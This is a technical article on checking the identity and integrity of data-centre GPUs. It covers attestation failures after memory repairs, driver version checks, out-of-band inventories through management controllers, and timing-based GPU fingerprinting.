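| Reading | Before the repair, driver 550.90.07 | After the repair, driver 550.90.07 | After the repair, driver 550.127.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | …0388 | …0388 | …0388 |
| GPU UUID | GPU-2b60… | GPU-2b60… | GPU-2b60… |
| Hash of the two identifiers | a95d… | a95d… | a95d… |
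| Signed device identifier | …7719 | …7719 | …7719 |
| Measurement result | Success | Fail | Success |

A repaired GPU very probably keeps its identifiers, because the board stays the same and NVIDIA defines the UUID as immutable. The signed device identifier should also stay the same, because the chip is also unchanged. NVIDIA doesn't explicitly confirm that a repaired GPU keeps its identifiers, however.

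An operator who compared only the identifier hashes would therefore miss a permanent change to the hardware. That is acceptable for detecting theft, because the board is still in its slot, but less so for someone buying used boards, who would want to know about the repair. An unauthorised change inside the GPU could also leave the hash unchanged.

The measurement does reveal the change, but not whether anybody approved it. Suppose a cluster has 8,000 Hopper GPUs on driver 550.90.07, technicians have repaired 80 of them, and somebody has tampered with one other. If the tampering also alters a measurement, 81 GPUs will fail, and the chance that a randomly chosen failure is the tampered one is

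1/81 ≈ 1.2%.

After examining a few dozen repaired boards, the staff will probably start to ignore the alarm. Exempting repaired GPUs from the check would let anyone tamper with those 80 unnoticed. Upgrading the driver is much better, because the 80 repaired GPUs should then pass and the one that still fails will stand out.

After the upgrade, an attestation pass no longer distinguishes a repaired GPU from an unrepaired one. An operator who wants to know which GPUs have been repaired has to keep the raw measurements or good repair records.

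Cloud companies can also prevent some false alarms by keeping measured values stable. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes how Google does this for the firmware of its virtual machines, so that updates don't cause attestation to block customers' work. Cloud companies can't do this for a repair whose purpose is to change the hardware permanently.

### Three driver versions for one GPU

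Before upgrading, the operator has to know which driver each GPU is using. For an attested GPU, the operator may find up to three versions: the version that the host reports, the version in the GPU's signed report, and the version of the manifest that the verifier used.

All three can agree even when somebody has edited the kernel driver, since attestation doesn't measure it.

NVIDIA has one error for a report whose driver version differs from the host's, and another for measurements that don't match the manifest. A third, *NVAT_RC_GPU_EVIDENCE_DRIVER_RIM_VERSION_MISMATCH*, means the manifest is for a different driver version from the one in the report. The repaired Hopper GPUs had only the measurement error. Their driver versions could all agree because the problem was in the expected values for that version.

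When the versions disagree, the cause is often an unfinished update. If an administrator installs a new driver package but doesn't restart the server, the old driver keeps running. An inventory based on installed packages will then show the new version, while the GPU's report still shows the old one.

In confidential-computing mode, the driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, and NVIDIA tells operators not to install it on the host (operations guide, 2025), so an inventory agent on the host may have no driver version to report. NVIDIA has also added support for several protected virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU (release notes, 2025). Eight GPUs in the same server could therefore legitimately have eight different driver versions, each chosen by a different tenant.

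### Approved versions and upgrades

An operator can automate part of the comparison with a list of approved versions. For confidential computing, NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and mode. The list has to be specific to each GPU model, because firmware that is too old for one can be fine for another. For driver 580.65.06, NVIDIA's release notes require at least VBIOS 96.00.D9 on an H100 or H200 but only 96.00.5E on an H800.

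Programs can also get the order of versions wrong. A program that sorts versions as text puts 550.127.05 before 550.54.14, because 1 comes before 5, so it treats the corrected driver as older than all the affected ones except 550.113. It should instead compare each dot-separated part as a number, reading the parts of VBIOS versions as hexadecimal.

The lists can contain mistakes. In March 2026 the server maker Lenovo corrected a VBIOS version in its guide to confidential computing on Hopper servers. An earlier copy of the guide gave 97.00.6E.00.06 for the firmware release concerned. This was probably the version Lenovo corrected, because in NVIDIA's release notes Hopper versions begin with 96, and those for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, begin with 97. Anyone who had copied it into an approved list would have had false alarms from every correctly configured server of that kind.

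Before approving a version, the operator should check that NVIDIA has published a manifest for it, since without one attestation will fail on every GPU that uses that version. The public service described on the IETF wiki can list all available manifests. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that the service had no manifest for one H200 VBIOS version, though it had one for an apparently newer version.

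Operators usually upgrade a few servers first so that a bad driver doesn't stop the whole cluster. This first group should include at least one GPU with a repaired memory channel, because a group without any would have passed on 550.90.07 without revealing the problem. CUDA forward compatibility normally lets programs built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on an older driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support it in confidential-computing mode. The operator may therefore have to upgrade applications and drivers together, which can slow the process down.

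During the upgrade, both the old and the new driver are legitimate. The approved list should record which servers may still have the old one, and until when. A repaired GPU that passes attestation in an upgraded server can fail when moved to one still waiting for its upgrade, even though the GPU itself has not changed.

If the new driver causes trouble and the operator goes back to 550.90.07, the repaired GPUs will fail again. Firmware is harder to reverse, because NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper systems used for confidential computing from release 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If a GPU had the 1.8.0 firmware last month and has an older version today, the operator should check the serial number, because a replacement board from old stock is more plausible than an unsupported downgrade.

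### What an unexpected version suggests

An unexpected driver version is weak evidence of tampering and even weaker evidence of a swapped GPU. The driver is on the server's disk or in a virtual machine, so someone could replace all eight GPU boards without changing it. A swap can change the VBIOS version, but an ordinary update is a more common cause.

Most old driver versions have mundane explanations, such as a server that was offline during the upgrade or an old disk image that somebody restored. Others result from policy. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company asked NVIDIA whether it had to fix a serious driver flaw on GPU servers with no outside connection. If the operator of such a network decides to wait, its servers will run an old driver for months for a reason everyone involved knows.

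If a version is newer than expected, an administrator may have installed a security fix before anyone updated the approved list. Doing so was reasonable after NVIDIA closed two vulnerabilities in the software of its eight-GPU Hopper systems, and heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* urged administrators to update.

An attacker may also install an old version to exploit a flaw that NVIDIA has fixed. The operator should therefore update an outdated server even when the explanation is innocent. If the same server returns to the old version after the update and there is no work order for the change, the operator should investigate fully.

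### One failed check, step by step

Suppose a company runs its own confidential virtual machines on H100s and still uses driver 550.90.07. The GPU whose serial number ends in 0388 passed attestation on Monday and fails on Tuesday.

The company should first stop sending private data to the GPU and save the full result with the signed evidence. NVIDIA's general advice for a mismatch begins with resetting the GPU and reloading the driver, but a reset could erase whatever caused the failure.

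The next step is to see which part of the check failed. Here, only the measurements don't match. The signature, nonce and certificates passed, and the verifier fetched both manifests and checked NVIDIA's signatures on them, which rules out a network fault or a missing manifest. The memory repair could not have explained an invalid signature or a revoked certificate.

The company then compares the identifiers with the baseline. The serial number, UUID and signed device identifier (…7719) all match, so the GPU has not been swapped for another.

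The repair history is more informative. A work order shows that a technician took the server out of service on Monday evening because of memory errors, ran NVIDIA's diagnostics and put the same board back. The order lists no replacement part, so a program that looks only for new serial numbers would have missed the repair. The company should find the diagnostic report and check that it mentions a disabled memory channel. An order with only the words "memory tested" would make the repair plausible but not confirm it.

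The GPU's error history can also help, since replaced memory rows stay replaced for the life of the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. But software can produce wrong totals. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a miscalculated error counter that showed 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Updating the driver fixes the counter and makes the total fall sharply, which an operator who didn't know about the error could mistake for a sign that somebody had changed the board.

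The company next checks the driver version. The virtual machine and the signed report both give 550.90.07, and the verifier used the matching manifest. The VBIOS version is on the approved list. The company also confirms that the GPU is not in a special developer mode that makes attestation fail by design. Finally, it looks for advisories about this driver and finds 550.90.07 on NVIDIA's list.

The memory repair now explains everything, but the company can still test the explanation. The fuses are permanent, so the GPU should fail attestation every time with the old driver, and it should pass with the corrected one.

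The company should therefore reset the GPU and repeat the check with 550.90.07 before upgrading. If it upgraded first, the restart might clear a temporary fault, and the pass would seem to confirm that the repair had caused the failure. If the GPU fails again on the same measurement, the company should install 550.127.05 or later, restart, and run the check with a new nonce. It should also check an unrepaired GPU with both drivers. If that GPU also fails with the old driver, the repair can't be the whole explanation.

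An intermittent failure doesn't fit the memory repair. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) describes an H100 on Google's cloud that repeatedly failed on one firmware measurement in February and March 2026. Restarting the virtual machine didn't help, but stopping it completely and starting it again did. The driver was 580.126.09, much newer than the correction for repaired memory. Because the wrong value was identical on both dates, lripoll96 doubted that it was random corruption, but they had not found the cause.

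Fully stopping and restarting a cloud instance can also give the customer a different physical GPU. In a case like this one, the GPU that passed may have been a different device, while the faulty one went to the next customer. Comparing the signed device identifiers from before and after the restart would show whether the GPU had changed, and the company with the repaired H100 should do the same after its own retest.

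| Result of the retest | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with the old driver, passes with the corrected one | The memory repair | Return the GPU to service and record the repair |
| Passes with the old driver after a reset | A temporary fault or setting | Keep the evidence and check more often for a while |
| Passes, but with a different device identifier | A different GPU answered | Find the original GPU and the reason for the change |
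| Still fails with the corrected driver | A defect, tampering or an unknown repair | Keep the GPU out of service and prepare to remove it |

### When to remove the GPU

NVIDIA advises customers to stop using a system and find a replacement if the measurements still don't match in normal production mode with supported versions. This is sensible for a customer who needs a safe machine immediately, but the advice doesn't mention authorised repairs. An operator who relied on it alone could have discarded a repaired Hopper GPU, even though NVIDIA introduced the repair to prevent needless returns.

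Removing a board for physical examination also takes time and can introduce new faults. Dell's *PowerEdge* describes a case in which a diagnostic tool reported failed connections between pairs of H100s, and continued to do so after both GPUs and the bridges between them had been replaced. The connections were spares that are inactive by design.

The operator should therefore remove a GPU for only two reasons. The first is that the same device, with the same signed identifier, keeps failing with the corrected driver and an approved VBIOS after a complete power-off, while similar GPUs with the same versions pass. If those GPUs fail too, the cause is more likely to be the software or the manifest. The second is that the device identifier has changed without a matching work order, even if every measurement passes, because somebody has probably installed a different GPU. The label may show which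 one. An old driver, or a mismatch that disappears after the upgrade, does not justify removal.

Whoever removes the board should record its slot, photograph the label and compare the serial number with the inventory. They can then look for signs of a replaced chip or added parts, and test the board alone in a server that the operator trusts. If it passes there with the same driver and VBIOS, the most likely cause is the original server. If it fails there too, the GPU may be altered or simply defective. It may also have had a repair that NVIDIA has not yet documented, so the operator should send NVIDIA the mismatched values before accusing the technician.

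## Management controllers: a second view of the same hardware

Before removing a suspect GPU, an operator can get a second reading of the server's hardware from the baseboard management controller (BMC), without opening the server. The BMC is a small separate computer inside most data-centre servers, with its own firmware, user accounts and network connection. It keeps running when the main operating system has crashed or is switched off, so administrators often use it to restart machines remotely.

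### What the controller can list

Programs usually communicate with a BMC through Redfish, a standard management interface from the industry group DMTF. A program sends the BMC a web request, such as one for the list of network cards, and gets structured text back. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, Redfish is on by default in DGX H100 and H200 servers. It covers the processors, memory, storage, power supplies and PCI Express devices, and each of the eight GPUs has its own numbered entry. The firmware list in NVIDIA's example has 66 entries. An inventory based on NVML would miss many of these parts, such as the power supplies and the switches that connect PCI Express devices.

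The controller needs its own way to read a GPU's serial number. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues, draft version 0.5) proposes a common method for all manufacturers. The specification is for the Open Compute Project, in which large data-centre companies agree on hardware designs. It requires every GPU card to have a small memory chip that holds the board's serial number and part number. The controller reads this chip over separate low-speed wiring, without going through the driver. Boards that carry several GPUs need the same memory chip and a management controller of their own.

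Reading a serial number from the management controller removes the need to trust the host, but the number is still unsigned text, and anyone who can rewrite the controller's firmware can change it.

### One request and one reply

The controller uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), another DMTF standard, to get signed evidence. The evidence is much like that in GPU attestation, but the controller can get it even when the main operating system isn't running.

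*Redfish SPDM Attestation Support* (Sun, 2023) describes a design for SPDM attestation in OpenBMC, open-source firmware for management controllers. After startup, the controller looks for components that support SPDM, fetches their certificates and waits for requests. A server with four GPUs would have four certificates.

NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* documents a complete exchange for BlueField, the company's data-processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network card with its own processors, which can take over networking and security work from the server. BlueField also has its own BMC. An operator can request evidence from a security processor inside BlueField, which measures the card's Arm processors and network functions, and from a separate security chip, which measures the BMC's firmware.

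A request to the first of these goes as follows:

1. The operator's program downloads the security processor's certificate chain from the BMC.
2. It sends a request with a new nonce. It can ask for particular measurements, but gets all of them by default.
3. The BMC replies with a task number and the status "Running", while it collects the measurements from the security processor.
4. The program keeps checking the task until the status is "Completed".
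5. It then downloads the signed measurements, together with the names of the hash and signature methods.

The BMC doesn't evaluate the result, so a verifier still has to check it as it would a GPU's signed report. NVIDIA's sample request includes a nonce, and a program that copied it would send the same number every time instead of a new random one.

The BMC also logs every request for measurements. If the log shows a request at a time when the operator's verifier didn't send one, somebody else made it. NVIDIA's sample log entry includes the time of the request but not who made it.

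### Network cards, DPUs and switches

In a large AI system, a thief or spy may be more interested in the network than in the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, its Infra Controller pairs each server with a BlueField DPU and relies on it to keep tenants' Ethernet traffic apart. If somebody replaced the DPU, the server's eight GPUs would keep their serial numbers and pass attestation, even though the new card might be able to observe the server's traffic.

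The Infra Controller has a good chance of detecting a replaced DPU, because it matches each DPU to its server by serial number. The server's BMC lists the card among its PCI Express devices, and the DPU reports its own serial number through its own BMC. NVIDIA classes both readings as critical, because without them the software can't match DPUs to servers. A replacement card would have a new serial number in both places, and the operator can check that change against the work orders.

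The switches that connect the GPUs in a rack need checks too. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switch tray of a GB200 rack system, where the tray's BMC can collect signed measurements for five components:

- the BMC's own firmware
- an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed
- the startup firmware of the tray's CPU
- the firmware of each of the two NVSwitch chips

In each case, a security chip next to the component holds the key and measures the component's stored firmware. The signature therefore identifies the security chip, and only indirectly the switch. The tray also has a sixth source of evidence, which measures the programs that start the switch's operating system. Operators can get this evidence only through that operating system, so a check that uses only the BMC would miss an altered startup program.

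NVIDIA's lists of supported networking parts are short. The table combines the SPDM list in NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* with the devices whose reference values NVIDIA publishes through its manifest service, according to its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*.

| Component | On the SPDM list | On the manifest service's list |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards | Yes | Yes |
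| BlueField-3 DPU | Yes | Yes |
| NVLink6 switch chip | Yes | No |
| External security chips, such as those in the GB200 switch tray | Yes | No, but NVIDIA provides reference values for the tray |

Both lists cover only networking products, so the absence of GPUs doesn't mean a BMC can't request evidence from them. The absence of BlueField-2 matters more because the Infra Controller supports it. An operator may therefore have DPUs of both generations in the same cluster but get signed evidence only from the newer ones.

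The reference values can't show that a network card is the same one as before. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* lists what that card signs, including hashes of its firmware and the codes for its manufacturer and model. These are the same on every card of the same type with the same firmware and settings, so a genuine replacement would match. To recognise a particular card, the operator can use the certificate that NVIDIA installs during manufacturing, which is presumably unique. The operator could also use part of the chip's unique identifier. It is in a larger measurement that has no reference value and also contains a nonce, so a program should extract the identifier and compare only that.

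Customers can also install their own certificates in a ConnectX-8, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*. A company that did this on delivery could later check that a card is one of its own, not just that NVIDIA made it. The company may need separate software to read its certificates, because the BMC interfaces described above use only the slot that holds NVIDIA's.

### AMD and the common standards

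In their draft, Blocker and colleagues require GPUs to support SPDM 1.1 or later and to take new measurements for every request. They work for NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, not AMD, so the draft is weak evidence of what AMD's GPUs do.

AMD offers Redfish on at least some of its GPU systems. The controller for its MI300X GPUs accepts Redfish commands and runs OpenBMC, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025). This fits the draft's requirements for boards with several GPUs.

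Support for SPDM is less clear. For its MI350 series, AMD advertises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" to verify that a GPU is genuine. DICE is a method of deriving a device's keys, similar to the one the H100 uses for its attestation key. SPDM is a protocol for requesting evidence, and a device can support either without the other. AMD's *Satellite Controller* guide has a chapter on SPDM attestation, but the guide covers the Alveo accelerator cards, a different product line. Before signing a contract, a buyer who needs signed evidence from AMD GPUs through the BMC should therefore ask the server maker to demonstrate a request.

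### Comparing the two lists

Suppose the operator has two lists for the eight-GPU server from the earlier examples, an in-band list from the inventory agent and an out-of-band list from the BMC. The operator compares the lists with each other and with the baseline, and requests signed evidence from each component that supports SPDM.

| Result | Innocent explanations | Suspicious explanations |
|---|---|---|
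| Both lists agree | Nothing has changed, or both show an approved replacement | Both show a replacement that nobody approved, or both repeat the same false number |
| Only the operating system's list has changed | The driver has failed, a virtual machine has taken over the GPU, or the BMC's list is out of date | Somebody has altered the host's software to hide a GPU |
| Only the BMC's list has changed | The agent has not run since a repair, or the management wiring is faulty | Somebody has replaced a GPU and made the host report the old one |
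| A component answers without a valid signature | The part doesn't support SPDM, or the verifier has the wrong certificates | The part is counterfeit, or somebody has altered its answer |

When the two lists agree, the operator still has to compare them with the baseline. If both now show …0922 in the fifth slot, the device there has almost certainly been replaced, and the operator then has to check whether there is a work order for the replacement.

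If the fifth GPU is missing from the agent's list but the BMC still lists …0415, the board is probably still there and has stopped responding to the driver. This helps distinguish a failed GPU from a stolen one, which produced much the same record in the Fleet Intelligence example. The BMC's list could be out of date, though. Under the draft specification, a controller looks for devices again after a power cycle or its own reset, so the operator can reset the BMC and check whether …0415 is still listed. Resetting the BMC usually doesn't interrupt the server's work.

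The most valuable disagreement is a change that appears only in the BMC's list. In the earlier example of a false inventory, somebody replaced the fifth GPU and altered the host so that it kept reporting …0415. A BMC that reads the board's memory chip would list …0922. The operator should first run the agent again, because by default its inventory can be an hour old, while the BMC usually finds the devices before the operating system starts. If the two numbers still differ, somebody should open the server and read the GPU's label.

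If a GPU disappears from the BMC's list but the operating system continues to run jobs on it, the GPU is still installed. The cause is probably a loose connector in the management wiring or a fault in the controller.

How to interpret the last row of the table depends on whether the component has ever produced a valid signature. A BlueField-2 that has never signed anything is just an older model. If a BlueField-3 signed correctly last month but can't today, the operator should repeat the request with a new nonce. A common programming mistake could be downloading the result before the new task has finished, which might return the previous answer and its nonce. If the signature itself is still invalid, and other BlueField-3 cards pass with the same certificates, the operator should take the card out of service.

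A valid signature on unexpected measurements is a separate problem, often with an innocent cause. The two NVSwitch chips in a tray should run the same firmware, but may differ briefly during an update, according to NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements*. NVIDIA's reference values also assume that no debugging permission is active, so a ConnectX-8 can fail to match them when it has one, such as the type for customer support.

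### When both lists have the same source

Two matching lists are strong evidence only if each could be wrong independently of the other, and often they can't be. The driver and the BMC may both get a serial number from firmware on the same GPU, and if that firmware reports a false number, both lists will be wrong. On the GB200 switch tray, for example, operators can get the SPDM evidence through the BMC or through the switch's operating system, but the same security chips sign it either way. If the operator uses the operating system and doesn't supply a nonce, the BMC generates one.

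Signed evidence from both routes also depends on one manufacturer. For its networking products, NVIDIA vouches for the devices and supplies the expected measurements. A mistake in a manifest, like the one that made repaired Hopper GPUs fail verification, would affect the result on either route.

The BMC can't forge a component's signature, but it can withhold an answer, and the names and slots in its list are unsigned. Sun notes that there is no universal way to match a PCI Express device's address to its entry in the BMC's inventory, so each manufacturer has to do the matching itself. If a manufacturer makes a mistake, valid evidence from the fourth GPU could appear under the fifth.

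Controllers have security flaws too. A privileged user could crash services in AMD's MI300X controller with malformed Redfish commands, and Supermicro lists two other flaws, one of high severity. Somebody could also replace the controller, which on AMD's eight-GPU boards is a small removable card, as ServeTheHome's *This is the AMD SMC for its Instinct UBB* shows. A server inventory should therefore include the BMC's serial number and firmware version.

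The same people often administer the host and the BMC. DGX servers have an internal network link between the two, so an intruder on the host who finds the BMC password may not need access to the separate management network. A BMC administrator can change its accounts, update firmware and override the rule that normally prevents firmware downgrades.

The second list is most useful when different people control the host and the BMC, as when a cloud company rents out whole servers. The company designs its checks assuming that a tenant may have altered anything on the host. NVIDIA built the Infra Controller on the principle that "the machine is untrustworthy". The software monitors servers only out-of-band and blocks the tenant's access to the BMC. According to NVIDIA's *Machine Validation v2.0*, it also runs some tests on the host, but before a tenant gets the machine. A tenant who falsified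 the agent's list could not change the BMC's list unless the BMC had a flaw.

The second list helps a government inspector much less, because the company under inspection controls both the host and the BMC and could alter the unsigned entries in both lists to match. The inspector should therefore give more weight to the signed evidence, and still count the boards in the rack.

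## Topology certificates: recognising a GPU by its timing

A GPU tenant usually can't compare two lists of hardware, because the cloud company controls the management controller. The company may also control the software that reports the serial number, and many GPUs can't sign evidence. The tenant may have little more than the model name on the invoice, but can still run programs on the GPU and time them.

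In June 2026, two researchers proposed using such measurements to make a topology certificate, a file that describes the pattern of delays inside a GPU. If the tenant later measures the same pattern, the GPU is probably the same one. The method needs neither special privileges nor a key from NVIDIA. The researchers tried it on five rented GPUs from three generations.

### Measuring the delays

A GPU computes in units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs); the RTX 5090 has 170. The SMs share the GPU's memory and an L2 cache, which keeps copies of recently used data closer to them. The cache has many slices, and a request takes longer to reach a distant slice than a near one, so each SM has its own set of delays.

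The pattern can also differ between chips of the same model. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers switch off defective SMs to avoid discarding the whole chip. The H200's full chip design has 144 SMs, but an H200 uses only 132. Which 12 NVIDIA disables depends on where that chip's defects are.

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, describe a probe of this kind in detail. They ran it on a data-centre GPU with 142 working SMs:

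1. The program uses one SM at a time, so that the others don't slow it down, and records that SM's number.
2. The SM reads a value from the L2 cache. The value determines the address of the next read, so the SM can't start that read until the first has finished.
3. After 8,192 reads, the program divides the elapsed clock cycles by the number of reads.
4. It repeats this for 256 memory addresses and for every SM.

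If the reads in step 3 took 2,285,568 cycles, for example, the average delay would be

2,285,568 ÷ 8,192 = 279 cycles.

The result is a table with 142 rows and 256 columns. On the L40, the delays ranged from 222.5 to 339.2 cycles, or about 89 to 136 nanoseconds. Repeating a measurement typically changed it by only 0.006 cycles. A simple formula explained 87% of the variation:

delay ≈ overall average + effect of the SM + effect of the memory address.

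The certificate's probe also measures the delays between SMs and memory regions, using a series of reads that each depend on the result of the one before. Ordinary programs would reveal the pattern of delays less clearly, because a busy GPU works on other requests while it waits. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server GPU, the certificate's designers increased the number of thread groups reading memory at once. The read speed rose from 11 gigabytes per second with 8 groups to 1,637 gigabytes per second with about 3,000, where it levelled off and most of the individual delays no longer mattered.

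### From measurements to a certificate

The raw data from the experiments came to 76 megabytes, so a program condenses the measurements into statistics. The certificate contains these statistics, the probe's settings, hashes of its code, some network measurements and a compressed archive of the raw data. A verifier can check all of these without a GPU.

The hashes reveal later edits to the raw data, but not delays that somebody invented from the start. The word "certificate" is a little misleading, because no authority vouches for a topology certificate as NVIDIA does for the certificates in its signed attestation. The topology certificate's designers acknowledge that it proves only that the evidence is consistent, not that the firmware is genuine.

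To use the certificate, the tenant first enrols the GPU by measuring it once and keeping the result. To check the GPU later, the tenant repeats the measurement and compares the two patterns. The table shows a simplified example with made-up delays for four SMs.

| SM | Enrolled GPU | Same GPU, a week later | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 262.1 | 264.1 | 275.0 |
| Second | 281.4 | 283.5 | 268.3 |
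| Third | 270.8 | 272.8 | 290.2 |
| Fourth | 295.7 | 297.6 | 276.5 |
| Average | 277.5 | 279.5 | 277.5 |

The pattern of delays across SMs distinguishes the different GPU from the enrolled one, although their average delays are exactly the same. A tenant who looked only at overall speed would miss the swap. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of delays rise and fall together, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated. The enrolled GPU's delays a week later have a correlation of almost exactly 1 with its original delays, even though every SM has become about two cycles slower. The different GPU's delays have a correlation of about −0.25 with the enrolled GPU's.

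As with any other baseline, every later check will pass if the cloud company supplied the wrong GPU on the first day.

### Six hours on one GPU

The designers ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 snapshots, about one a minute. The median jitter, or variation in the delays over time, was 0.09 cycles. The differences between SMs were far larger, spanning about 64 cycles when Alpay and Başaran measured another RTX 5090. The designers give two different values for the minimum correlation, so it is less clear how much the worst measurements differed. The test also lasted only six hours, so it does not show whether a tenant could recognise a GPU after a month.

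In another experiment, a program classified fingerprints as coming from an RTX 5090 or an RTX PRO 6000, using only the shape of the pattern. It was right every time, without using the fingerprint being classified as a reference.

This result is much less impressive than it sounds, because the two GPUs are different products. The RTX PRO 6000 has 188 SMs, so a tenant could tell it from an RTX 5090 by counting SMs. The experiment doesn't show that the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s, which a tenant would need to do to notice a swap between GPUs of the same model. The designers acknowledge this and refer to earlier work on GPU fingerprinting, but the two papers they cite are about side-channel attacks, in which one program uses timing to spy on another. Evidence that GPUs of the same model can be told apart has to come from elsewhere.

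### Recognising a model by its memory layout

The certificate can also help check whether a GPU is the model on the invoice. To do this, the probe bypasses the caches and reads the main memory. The V100 has a single memory area that all SMs share, while the H200 has two partitions, each closer to some of the SMs. The B200 has two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package.

Other researchers have found similar layouts, and the table adds their measurements. *DGNA* (Liu, Chen and Carlson, 2026) reports measurements of the A100, H100 and RTX 5090. Fan and colleagues measured one H200. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the H20, a relative of the H100.

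| GPU | Generation | Memory areas | SMs closest to each area |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Volta | One | All |
| A100 | Ampere | Two | 46 and 62 |
| H100 | Hopper | Two | 66 and 66 |
| H200 | Hopper | Two | 68 and 64 on one chip |
| H20 | Hopper | Two | 42 and 36 |
| B200 | Blackwell | Two | 74 and 74 |
| RTX 5090 | Blackwell | One | All |

The layout can expose a crude substitution, such as a V100 presented as an H200. It is less helpful for telling similar models apart, because an H100 and an H200 both have 132 SMs and two memory areas. A verifier shouldn't require an exact split of SMs between the two areas, because the number in each depends on which SMs NVIDIA disabled. A rule that every H200 must have 66 SMs in each area would reject the genuine H200 in the table.

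The certificate seems to understate how much longer a B200 takes to read memory on the other die. Its designers found a difference of 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. Fan and colleagues measured about 552 cycles for memory on the same die and 920 for memory on the other, a difference of 368 cycles, or about 190 nanoseconds at the clock speed implied by the certificate's figures. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of 193.4 nanoseconds on the closely related B300. These two results agree closely, and both are about twelve times as large as the certificate's.

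Averaging might explain this. By default, CUDA spreads a program's memory across both dies. Suppose that a memory region happens to have 54% of its data on the first die and 46% on the second. On average, SMs on the first die would then read the region faster by only

(0.54 − 0.46) × 368 ≈ 29 cycles.

This is speculation, but whatever the cause, a verifier shouldn't expect other B200s to show a 30-cycle difference. The designers also rented their B200 only briefly and say a longer series of measurements is still needed.

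### Can timing distinguish two GPUs of the same model?

The best-known earlier attempt, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), investigated whether a website could recognise a visitor's computer by its GPU. A script made the browser draw several points at once. It gave one of the GPU's execution units a slow calculation and the others an easy one, so the total time depended mostly on the unit doing the slow one. The script moved the slow calculation from unit to unit to build a list of timings.

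Laor and colleagues tested 88 devices in nine groups, each with identical hardware. The group most relevant to a cluster was ten desktop computers with GTX 1650 cards, an NVIDIA consumer model. A classifier identified the right computer 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy varied a lot for other hardware, and the best result for 23 computers with one kind of Intel graphics was 63.7%.

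They also checked that the classifier was recognising the chip and not something else in the computer. They took two computers whose processors had built-in graphics and swapped the hard drives, which didn't change how the classifier labelled each computer. When they swapped the processors instead, the labels switched too.

The method was much less accurate outside the laboratory. Among 2,550 volunteers' devices, it identified the right device only 5.4% of the time when given one earlier set of measurements from each, and 9.2% of the time when given ten. That is far better than guessing, but too inaccurate to prove identity on its own. But a tenant has an easier task than a website, because the tenant can run programs directly on the GPU and needs to recognise only a few devices.

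Newer experiments on data-centre GPUs are more encouraging. Alpay and Başaran compared two L40s. Their average delays differed by 0.28 cycles, but their delay patterns had a correlation of 0.63, and a classifier told them apart every time. The main weakness is that the experiment used only two GPUs, in different servers with different driver versions. The chips probably caused most of the difference, but the drivers could have contributed. Measuring both GPUs in the same server with the same driver would help settle this.

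*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tested 24 H200s with a different method. All the SMs race to increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which they succeed. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. For each of two starting numbers, Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each GPU and enrolled eight of the runs as fingerprints. The remaining runs matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised the accuracy to 100%.

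This is the strongest evidence that timing can distinguish data-centre GPUs of the same model. It supports the idea behind the topology certificate more than the certificate itself, because it comes from timing a race for a counter, whereas the certificate uses a table of memory delays. Nobody has yet tested the certificate's probe on a large group of identical GPUs.

Coarser measurements don't work as well. Of the 28 H200s Fan and colleagues examined, 23 had the same number of SMs in each of their clusters, so these counts alone would not distinguish most of them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on small rounding differences in calculations, but it identifies only the GPU's model. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), Alpay and Başaran found that two RTX PRO 6000s gave identical results for the same calculations but consistently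 differed slightly in speed.

Recognising a GPU is also harder in a large cluster than in a small test. Tee and Happel's 24 GPUs form 276 pairs. Even if none of these pairs looked alike, about 1% of pairs in general still could. At that rate, each GPU in a cluster of 8,000 would have around 80 lookalikes. This would be a serious problem for an operator searching the whole cluster for a missing board, but less so for a tenant comparing one GPU with one enrolled fingerprint, because a substitute would have about a 1% chance of passing.

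The tenant also has to decide how much a fingerprint may differ before it counts as a different GPU. Most of these tests matched each fingerprint to the closest known device, which always produces a match, even if the real GPU is gone. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, so a strict limit would cause false alarms.

### What could change a fingerprint

A fingerprint is useful only if it varies less over time than between GPUs. The table lists some events that could change it and what the experiments above show about them.

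| Event | Possible effect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | Small changes in individual delays | Stable for six hours on an RTX 5090 and one hour on an L40 |
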